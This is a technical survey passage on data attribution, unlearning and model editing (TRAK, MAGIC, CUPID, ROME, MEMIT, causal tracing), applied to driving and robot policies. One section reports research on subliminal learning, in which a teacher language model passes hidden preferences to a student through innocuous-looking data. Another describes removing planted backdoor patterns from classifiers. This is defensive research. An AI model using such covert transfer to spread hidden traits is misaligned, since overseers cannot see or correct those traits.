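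Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) report in *TRAK* that their method, also called TRAK, gets similar accuracy with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. TRAK treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values, which lets it represent each training example by its gradient. These gradients can have millions of entries, so TRAK shortens them with a random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two of them are. It then applies an influence formula for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, to the shortened gradients. It averages the results over several networks trained on random parts of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. Park and colleagues dropped the curvature correction that repairs the stopping example because it made little difference in their tests.

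To measure accuracy, researchers train new models on random subsets of the data and compare the models' actual outputs with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates each training example's influence exactly instead of approximating it. Training is a long series of gradient steps, and each step depends on the weights given to the examples in it. MAGIC works backwards from the last step, calculates how each step passed on a small change in an example's weight, and adds up the contributions. For classifiers trained without a random 1% of CIFAR-10, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier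 methods did no better than guessing.

Part of this gap arises because TRAK was designed to answer a different question. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, for example because they start from different random weights. TRAK estimates what would happen on average over such runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the random choices and asked about one particular model. Their question is harder, but it is the right one for an engineer whose cars all run the same network.

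MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of a training run for each output it explains. Explaining 50 failures separately would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, but an engineer could combine them into a single output, such as the average speed at 50 stop signs, and explain that instead. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have small effects, and finding a smooth version of a standard procedure can take work.

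Even an exact influence is only a slope, so MAGIC would also give 0.75 for the four stopping speeds. Its accuracy declines as the share of deleted data rises from 1% towards 20%, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested only random deletions.

### Demonstrations that make a robot fail

All these methods trace a single output, such as the label for one picture. But a failed drive consists of hundreds of actions, each of which changes what the car sees next. The recordings don't contain the correct action for situations that arose only because the policy was driving. A policy can also predict recorded actions well but drive badly, as the copycat policies did.

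Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted influence functions to this problem for robot arms trained by behaviour cloning. They let the trained policy attempt the task m times and give each attempt a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in an attempt, they estimate how much each action in a demonstration raised the probability that the policy would choose it. A demonstration's score is

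(1/m) · Σ over attempts of (R/H) · (sum of its influences on the actions in that attempt)

where H is here the number of steps in an attempt. The formula comes from reinforcement learning. It makes it possible to estimate how the success rate depends on the weights from the attempts alone, without a model of the physics.

In an example with one successful and one failed attempt, demonstration A has a total influence, after division by H, of 0.6 on the actions in the success and 0.1 on those in the failure. Its score is (0.6 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. Demonstration B has influences of 0.2 and 0.7, so its score is −0.25. An engineer would remove B and retrain. If the result R instead recorded whether a car came to a full stop, the clips that contributed most to rolling through would get the lowest scores.

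Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, and on three tasks for a real robot arm with 120 to 160. The policies were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into an action. Their action probabilities are hard to compute, so the researchers substituted the size of the network's output and used it with TRAK's shortened gradients. The training loss, a more obvious substitute, worked poorly, and the demonstrations it ranked highest rarely resembled what the robot was doing.

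In one of the real tasks, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but most of the horizontal pulls had a white background. In front of a white background, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). CUPID gave low scores to the horizontal pulls with a white background. After the researchers removed low-scoring demonstrations and retrained, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%). A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few attempts the exact rates are uncertain.

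CUPID had only the results of the attempts, with no indication that the background might matter. A competing method, which trained a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top, which was present in them but did not cause them.

In another task, the robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third lifted it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID curated the demonstrations, the policy lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

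Picking demonstrations by their apparent quality did not work as well. In the simulated tasks, a quality-based method found more of the demonstrations that people had rated highly, but its policies were no better than CUPID's and sometimes worse. With the recycling bin, quality measures gave lower scores to the lifting demonstrations because they varied more. A similar measure might treat the rare full stops in driving data as noise.

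### From a robot arm to a car

Three hundred demonstrations are very few compared with a driving dataset. Scoring them all takes about as much compute as training the policy, which would be a lot for a large driving model. A smaller model might be able to do the scoring instead. In CUPID, demonstrations selected with small policies also improved π0, a much larger vision-language-action model, when used for fine-tuning. Selecting data with a small model probably works best for flaws in the data itself, such as clumsy movements, because a large model may not share every shortcut of a small one.

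The attempts also have to include the failure being traced. CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 100 attempts, but its robots failed often. If a car mishandles one stop sign in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 test drives past a stop sign will include no failures, and the scores will then show only which clips support normal driving. Engineers would have to start the test drives in simulated copies of the situations where the car went wrong.

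A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a clip. In the bookshelf task, the researchers could sort the removed demonstrations by movement and background because they had designed the task around these two features. With ordinary street footage, someone would have to watch the lowest-scoring clips and guess what they have in common.

### Examples that act together

Often no single example is responsible. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to look for the smallest group of training pictures whose removal would change the label a model gives to a test picture. For about half of the test pictures, they needed to remove up to 200 or 250 of the 50,000 training pictures, although the search may have missed smaller groups. The upper figure is 0.5% of the training set, which in a collection of 10 million driving clips would be 50,000 clips. At ten seconds each, the clips behind one decision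 would take about 140 hours to watch.

Adding up individual scores also gives the wrong total when examples overlap. Suppose a car makes an illegal turn as long as at least one of two nearly identical clips is in its training set. Removing only one clip changes nothing, so a method that leaves out one example at a time gives each a score of zero, even though removing both would stop the turn. Datamodels do better because their random halves of the training set sometimes lack both clips. The regression gives each clip a coefficient of 0.5 and correctly predicts that the turn disappears if both are removed. But it also wrongly predicts that removing one clip would halve the number of turns.

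The four stopping speeds show the same problem without any duplicates:

| Clips removed | Speed from adding up the estimates | Speed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 0 | 3.75 mph | 4 mph |
| One 4 | 2.75 mph | 2.67 mph |
| Two 4s | 2.5 mph | 2 mph |
| All three 4s | 2.25 mph | 0 mph |

Each time a 4 is removed, the remaining 0 gains more weight, but the estimates assume that every removal has the same effect as the first. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for groups of removed examples, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. CUPID ignores interactions between examples, which Agia and colleagues expect to limit the gains when the selected set is large.

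### Traits that a reader cannot see in the data

A person can recognise a rolling stop by watching the clips. In some experiments, however, language models have learned a behaviour from data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public.

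Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They asked the student 50 questions about its favourite animal and collected 100 answers to each. When the teacher had been told it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

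The effect could disappear when the opening instruction changed. In one version, the student trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when the test used the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name. A tester who used only the Qwen instruction would have missed the effect. Dolphins showed no transfer in these experiments.

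The size of the effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized corrections and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that others have also found the effect only with low-rank training but regard that as part of the mechanism. Whether it is called an artifact matters little in practice, because low-rank training is a common way to fine-tune large models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

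A teacher can pass a preference to a student through ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and the student picked up a preference for dolphins. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks.

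Attribution could in principle find such examples, because it uses gradients and doesn't depend on what a person can see. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the digits on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. Leaving these digits out of the training loss eliminated the effect, but identifying them requires access to the teacher. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning? Not Reliably* (2026) concludes that attribution is not a reliable filter. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, however, claims that its method, STIFLE, can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

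All of these experiments used language models, and the evidence for transfer between different models is mixed. The closest case in driving is a policy that learns from another policy's drives, as when Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned PlanT-2 on simulated drives by several planners. If a habit could pass between driving policies in this way, watching the drives might not reveal it. A developer could still record which policy produced each drive and test that policy for bad habits. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests the same safeguard for text.

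### Retraining and unlearning

Attribution identifies clips but doesn't change the policy. All of CUPID's improvements came from retraining on the selected data, and the simulated tasks alone required training 500 policies, partly because the scores rank the demonstrations without showing how many to remove. In one simulated task, 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best result, but in another, removing almost any of them made the policy worse. As with the reweighted full stops, deleting a clip also removes everything else the policy learned from it.

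Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, without a new training run. The influence formula estimates how far the weights would move if an example were left out of training, so a simple method is to move them by that amount directly. Removing the full stop from the four clips this way changes the speed from 3 to 3.75, three quarters of the way to the retrained value. For one clip among thousands, the result would be almost exact if the loss were as simple as in this example.

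Correcting a common habit is much harder. In the earlier calculation for Tesla's stop signs, 99.5% of the clips showed the car rolling through at 3 mph, and the policy's speed was 2.985 mph. If engineers use the influence formula to unlearn all the rolling clips, the speed falls only to 2.970 mph, whereas retraining without those clips gives 0 mph. The formula fails here because each rolling clip, taken alone, closely matches the policy and so seems to have little effect on it.

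A better step uses only the gradient and curvature of the remaining clips, and in this example it reaches 0 immediately. In a real network, this amounts to fine-tuning on the remaining clips, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Georgiev and colleagues propose datamodel matching, which uses attribution to predict what the retrained model would output, then fine-tunes the existing model to produce those outputs. The result is limited by the accuracy of the predictions, which are least reliable when a large part of the data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom hope that MAGIC will allow "near-perfect unlearning", but in their experiments they only predict losses and do not change a trained model.

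To check whether unlearning has worked, engineers need to compare the edited policy with one that never trained on the deleted clips, which requires the training run they wanted to avoid. One such policy may not be enough, because retraining with different random choices gives different results. They can make the comparison with a small policy first, but success there would be only indirect evidence that unlearning works on the large one.

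## Rewriting one rule inside an image classifier

Deleting or reweighting clips changes a network only through more training. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) instead changed a visual rule directly by altering the weights of one layer in a trained network. They worked with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "teapot". In one test, they used a single altered picture to make a classifier treat snow as road.

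### A layer as a memory

The method comes from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, who edited networks that generate pictures. They treated one layer of such a network as a memory. At each location in the picture, the layer receives a list of numbers, the key, which describes what the earlier layers have detected there. The layer multiplies the key k by its weight matrix W and passes on another list of numbers, the value v:

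v = Wk

In a typical layer, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304. Calling this a memory suggests a way to edit the layer, though it doesn't change the computation. The same key matches similar places in many pictures, so a new value for the "dome" key should change every dome the network draws.

Bau and colleagues tried this on a network that generates pictures of churches, assigning the value for trees to the key for domes. Across 10,000 pictures, the edit turned about 49% of dome pixels into trees, compared with 10% for fine-tuning all the weights. Unwanted change outside the domes, on a standard measure of visible difference, was 0.03 for the edit and 0.31 for fine-tuning. The training pictures had no trees growing out of churches, but the network could already draw both trees and churches.

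The edit would have no side effects if all keys were orthogonal, meaning that no key had a component along another. But a layer that takes in 512 numbers can have at most 512 orthogonal keys. A street contains many more patterns than that, so some of their keys must overlap, and changing the value for one key also changes the output for the keys it overlaps.

### One altered picture

To edit a classifier, Santurkar and colleagues used a pair of pictures to get a key for the unfamiliar concept and a value for a familiar one. For a classifier that fails on cars with wooden wheels, one picture shows a car with ordinary wheels, and the other is a copy with wooden wheels. The key is the chosen layer's input at the wheel in the altered copy, and the value is the layer's output at the wheel in the original. The edit changes W so that this key produces this value, and the later layers then process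 a wooden wheel much as they would an ordinary one.

Classifiers often mislabel vehicles in snow because their training data contain few examples of them. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) says that a network can learn that a vehicle in snow is a snowplough, and so mislabel a bus. Santurkar and colleagues took a picture of a vehicle on a road, replaced the road with snow, and edited the network to map the key for snow to the value for road. The edit improved the network's accuracy on real photographs of vehicles on snowy roads, although the only snow used to make the edit was artificial.

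In the other case study, the network had to ignore writing on an object. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, can mistake a teapot for an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Santurkar and colleagues mapped the key for the written label to the value for the same label left blank. Again, one pair of pictures was enough to correct most of the mistakes.

They compared these edits with fine-tuning on the same altered picture and its correct class. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss on one picture of a teapot in many ways, including by making "teapot" a more likely answer for every picture. The edit avoids this because it doesn't use the class. In larger tests, the researchers automatically altered a concept in many pictures and edited the network with three examples from one class. The edits also reduced errors in other classes that contained the concept,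 often by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning mainly reduced errors in the class it had trained on and could increase them in other classes.

As a side effect, the snow edit lowered accuracy on 246 pictures containing snow from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct answers. More than three answers may have changed, because the edit may have corrected some while making others wrong.

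A classifier can treat snow as road because it only has to identify the vehicle, but a car also has to brake earlier on snow. If the later layers of a driving policy received the value for dry road when the car was on snow, the car might find its lane more reliably but drive too fast for the surface.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

The edit has to give one key a new value while disturbing the other outputs as little as possible. Suppose the edit adds a matrix Δ to the weights, so that W' = W + Δ. The new value requires W'k = v, and therefore

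Δk = v − Wk

Many matrices satisfy this condition. Bau and colleagues choose the one that minimises the layer's total squared error on its stored associations. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer has received before. The original W already minimises the error on those keys, so the best Δ is the one that changes the old outputs least, meaning the one that minimises the sum of the squared entries of ΔK.

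The solution depends on C = KKᵀ, which records how often and how strongly the old keys use each direction. Setting the derivative to zero under the condition gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. If C has an inverse, then Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this into the condition gives Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the edited weights are

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. That row depends only on the key and C, and the new value determines how much of it to add to each row of W.

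Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the formula is not exact for them. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k and use gradient steps to find Λ. When they turned church domes into spires, using a slightly larger edit that combined ten such directions, the unwanted change was 0.02, compared with 0.29 when they trained the same layer with no restriction on direction. The unrestricted training also changed fewer of the dome pixels correctly.

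A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer outputs every key unchanged. Suppose it has received the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, which makes C = diag(4, 1). The edit should map the key k = (1, 1) to the value v = (0, 2).

The layer currently outputs (1, 1) for this key, so the required change v − Wk is (−1, 1). Dividing each part of the key by its entry in C gives C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The added row is therefore (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.2, 0.8), and the new weights are

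W' = [[0.8, −0.8], [0.2, 1.8]]

The key (1, 1) now produces (0, 2), as intended. The output for the common key (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), a shift of 0.2 in each component. The output for the rare key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 1.8), a shift of 0.8 in each.

### Why the damage falls on rare cases

The two shifts add up to 1 because (1, 1) is the sum of the two old keys, and in a linear layer the change for a sum equals the sum of the changes for its parts. An edit can therefore divide the shift between the old keys but not avoid it.

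If the common key takes a share s of the change and the rare key takes 1 − s, the squared changes over the five stored keys add up to 2 × (4s² + (1 − s)²). This is lowest at s = 0.2. The common key counts four times, so moving it is more expensive, and the cheapest edit puts most of the change on the rare one. The imbalance grows with the difference in frequency:

| Old keys | How the edit divides the change | Shift for the common key | Shift for the rare key | Sum of squared changes |
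|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 common, 1 rare | Equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 common, 1 rare | Using C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 999 common, 1 rare | Equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 999 common, 1 rare | Using C | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the edit almost completely overwrites the response to the rare key, yet the average shift over all 1,000 stored keys is only 0.002, so a locality test on randomly chosen situations would show almost no side effects.

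This is a sensible compromise for most uses of an image classifier, but on the road, rare situations can matter a great deal, such as a school bus with its stop arm out or a police officer directing traffic against the lights. C measures how often and how strongly a pattern occurs, but not how much harm could follow if the car handles it badly. An edit for a new sign could therefore leave motorway driving unchanged but weaken the response to a stop arm, if the new sign and the stop arm share features.

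Engineers could give the important rare cases more weight when calculating C. If the rare key in the example counted 16 times instead of once, C would be diag(4, 16), and the shares would reverse to 0.8 on the common key and 0.2 on the rare one. But this helps only with rare cases someone has thought to include, and it moves the damage to ordinary driving.

Another approach is to put the edit in a part of the network that it hardly uses. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes doing this in a language model by writing a new association between two words into the unit that was least active over a body of text. Where the first word occurred, the second rose from 578th place to first among the model's predictions. Elsewhere its position barely changed, from 778th to 782nd, and the loss on other text rose by 0.25%. The average harm is small, but a unit that is barely active in ordinary text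 may still be important for a few rare sentences, and damage to those would hardly show in an average over all the text.

### Later edits of vision models

The most successful follow-up work removes false cues, such as the written label. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used rank-one edits on classifiers whose training data contained a planted pattern. The network gave a particular wrong answer for 99.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the pattern. The researchers mapped the key from a picture with the pattern to the value from the same picture without it. With one such pair, the rate fell to 1.3%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 93.7%. Fine-tuning left the rate at 73% with one cleaned picture and 13% with 20.

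They also corrected a classifier's reliance on an accidental cue in its data. In a set of skin pictures, coloured patches appear only beside benign growths, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. It recognised 87.5% of benign growths with a patch but only 61.5% of those without. After an edit with ten cleaned pictures, it recognised 62.5% of those with a patch and 61% of those without. The edit removed the dependence on patches but didn't make the classifier better at recognising benign growths.

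Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer, but Yang, Akhtar and colleagues found that the best layer to edit varied from one error to the next. They estimate which layer contributes most to the difference between the two pictures, edit that layer, and repeat. On CIFAR-10, editing only the last layer left the planted pattern working 2.6% of the time, about twice as often as with their method.

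Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2021 method requires the user to specify what the new concept is, where it is in the picture and which familiar concept should replace it. Their method needs only a misclassified picture and its correct label. They trained a second network to choose which weights to change, then changed those weights by gradient steps.

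Most of the methods compared could correct the given picture almost every time, but correcting similar pictures without disturbing unrelated ones was much harder. ROME generalised poorly in these tests. It applies the same rank-one edit to facts in language models, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes. With the 2024 method, changing fewer weights protected unrelated pictures better but corrected fewer similar ones.

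The researchers also made the locality test harder by selecting 2,071 pictures that the original network was close to getting wrong. Ordinary test pictures are mostly easy, so a small change in the network rarely changes their labels. The equivalent test for a car would use signs that the policy can barely tell apart. An edit can also cause damage that appears only when conditions change, so *Edit at your own risk* (2023) evaluates edited models on data that differ from their training data.

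In one of these experiments, Kim and Do made a network forget a class of traffic sign. They calculated how fine-tuning had moved the network's average internal pattern for that class, then reversed the movement. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, accuracy on the forgotten sign fell from 99.6% to 0%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 99.2% to 98.6%. So at least in a sign classifier, the classes can be separate enough to edit one at a time. But the network had been fine-tuned on these same signs, and making it forget one is easier than teaching it a new one.

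Editing methods now also exist for models that combine pictures and text. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024), for example, presents VisEdit. These models are closer than image classifiers to the vision-language-action models in cars, but VisEdit corrects answers to questions about pictures rather than driving decisions.

### What the method would need to teach a new sign

Suppose engineers use this edit to teach a driving policy the new 10 km/h sign from the toy example, which looks like the old 30 sign except for its blue field. The policy would need a key that distinguishes the new sign from the old one. Let the old sign have the key (1, 0) and the new sign (1, s), where s is how strongly the layer responds to the blue field. With C = diag(4, 1) and s = 1, the old sign takes 20% of the change, as in the worked example. If the layer barely responds to the blue field, at s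 = 0.1, the old sign takes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 96%. If speed changes in proportion, an edit that slows the car from 30 to 10 km/h at the new sign would slow it to about 11 km/h at the old one. At s = 3, the old sign takes less than 3% of the change, and the car passes it at over 29 km/h.

A sign unlike anything in the training data raises another problem, because part of its key may lie in a direction that no earlier key used, and C then has no inverse. In an ideal linear layer, the whole edit could go into that direction without changing the output for any training example, just as the toy policy put the entire change on blue. But Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that C contains no information about such a direction, so the formula cannot properly separate the new key from the stored ones, and the edit can damage the outputs for the stored keys. Their edits avoid this because the false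 cue was already in the training data.

They also show that estimating a new key takes more pictures when conditions vary more, and that halving the error takes four times as many. One altered picture may therefore be enough for a printed label in good light, but not for a road sign in all weather.

The edit also needs an existing behaviour to copy. It could assign snow the value for road because the classifier already recognised roads. If the car already slows to 10 km/h at another sign, the edit could assign that sign's value to the new one. A value for a bus lane with restricted hours is much harder to find. The edit stores one value for one key, so the network would treat the lane as either closed or open all day, unless the key also contained the time.

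Finally, the borrowed value has to influence how the car drives. In a classifier, the layers after the edit produce a label, so a change in recognition usually changes that label. But a driving policy can recognise something without acting on it, as Alpamayo often did with obstacles in its lane. If the planner ignored signs in the same way, mapping a new sign to a familiar one would not change how the car drives.

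Engineers could check for this before editing any weights by showing the policy the new sign in a simulator, replacing the layer's output at the sign's location with the value for the familiar sign, and seeing whether the planned speed falls. They would also have to keep the simulation running after the sign leaves the picture, because the edit acts only while the layer receives the sign's key. The car would speed up again a few metres later unless another part of the policy retains the limit.

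## Locating and changing a fact in a language model

Sinitsin and colleagues found the best block of layers to edit in an image classifier by trying the blocks one by one. Knowing in advance where a network stores the behaviour to be edited would save time. Most research on whether this is possible concerns language models, particularly the facts they have learned.

### Facts as test cases

A simple fact has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an answer (Seattle). A researcher can therefore specify an edit exactly, for example by changing the answer to Paris, and easily write questions that test the edit's generalisation and locality. A driving rule such as "let buses pull out" has no ready-made test, because someone would first have to decide which scenes count and how much braking is enough.

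*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 factual edits. Each record has a false statement for the model to adopt, two rephrasings, and ten questions about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. The statements are false so that the model initially gives them a low probability and any success has to come from the edit.

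The locality test is much more sensitive when it asks about subjects similar to the edited one. On an older dataset that used randomly chosen facts, seven editing methods all scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model. On CounterFact, which asks about similar subjects, scores ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%.

### Tracing a fact through the network

GPT-2 XL, one of the models in the study, has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. It splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token with a list of numbers called its state. Each layer updates every state in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward module processes each token separately. A prompt of 12 tokens therefore produces 576 states, and any of them might carry the information that leads to "Seattle".

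Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the network three times to find the states that matter:

1. In the clean run, the network reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The network loses most of the information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
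3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite one state with its saved value. The remaining layers continue as usual, and the researchers measure how far the probability of "Seattle" returns. They repeat this run for every token and layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a case in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect of that state would be

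(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

so the state would recover half of what the noise removed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the network produces its next word there.

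Meng and colleagues then tested whether the feed-forward or attention modules in these layers were responsible. Restoring feed-forward modules at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. When they kept the later feed-forward modules at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers still did. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt.

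### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues used this result to choose where to edit. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one feed-forward module in the middle layers, using the same rank-one formula as the image edits. The key is the module's internal pattern at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. ROME then uses gradient steps to search for a value that makes the network answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals, because editing one property can also change what kind of thing the model describes the subject as. For example, editing an island's location could make the model describe it as a university campus.

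*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a second method, MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together. MEMIT minimises the total error over the old and new associations, and drops the requirement that each new key produce exactly its new value. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, it spreads the change over layers 3 to 8.

The scores below give the percentage of cases in which the right one of two answers was the likelier, so guessing would earn 50%.

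| Model and number of edits | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | ROME, one after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | MEMIT, all together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

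A single ROME edit did little damage to similar facts, measured against the unedited GPT-2 XL's locality score of 78.1. Fifteen volunteers compared texts after 50 edits and found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from restricted fine-tuning, but more consistent with the new fact. ROME began to deteriorate at around 32 edits, and at 10,000 it did no better than guessing. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 edits and kept most of its accuracy. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT also harms neighbouring facts when the edits are made one at a time.

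Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT does not cover spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning, or procedural knowledge, and a bus lane with restricted hours involves all three.

### Does the traced layer predict the best edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens to check the tracing result. On average, edits generalised best at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects were strongest. They took this as evidence that the network stores facts there.

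The average layer where tracing locates facts can match the average best layer for editing them, even if tracing doesn't predict the best layer for each fact. Suppose tracing places three facts in layers 2, 6 and 10, but all three are easiest to edit in layer 6. The average traced layer is also 6, yet an engineer who followed the trace would edit the wrong layer for two of the three facts.

Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact separately at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

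The tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. A regression using only the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failed edits at the last tested layer, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer. This left little for tracing to explain. Generalisation to rephrasings varied more among the other layers. For generalisation, the edited layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing may therefore provide some information about which edits generalise, but too little to guide the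 choice of layer.

### Four more kinds of edit

Tracing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing the fact than with replacing the answer. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task that come closer to what tracing measures. They tested each one with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

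| Aim of the edit | Largest gain from adding the tracing effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Give a false answer (Sweden) | 0.2 |
| Give the answer that the model produces when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Make the true answer (Spain) less likely | 0.3 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Give the true answer even though the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

The last variant uses the same noisy prompt as tracing and also aims to recover the true answer, but it has little practical use. Even for this variant, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

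Tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The researchers tested these facts separately in case most facts were too spread out for the choice of layer to matter. Other tests with GPT-2 XL, a second collection of facts and a different tracing method led to the same conclusion. All the tests used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights.

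### Why an edit can work in another layer

Each layer adds to the state it receives, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose three layers, A, B and C, each add to a score, and the network answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. For the Space Needle, they add 1, 6 and 1, for a total of 8. With a noisy subject, they add nothing. Restoring B alone recovers 6 of the 8 points, so tracing identifies B as the layer that contributes most.

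An engineer can change the answer by making B contribute −4 or by making A contribute −9. Either edit gives a total of −2 and has full efficacy, although tracing attributes only one eighth of the fact to A.

Hase and colleagues give much the same explanation. Causal tracing shows where a network carries information while it computes an answer, but someone editing the network needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward modules could store a given fact equally well, in which case the trace shows only where training happened to put it.

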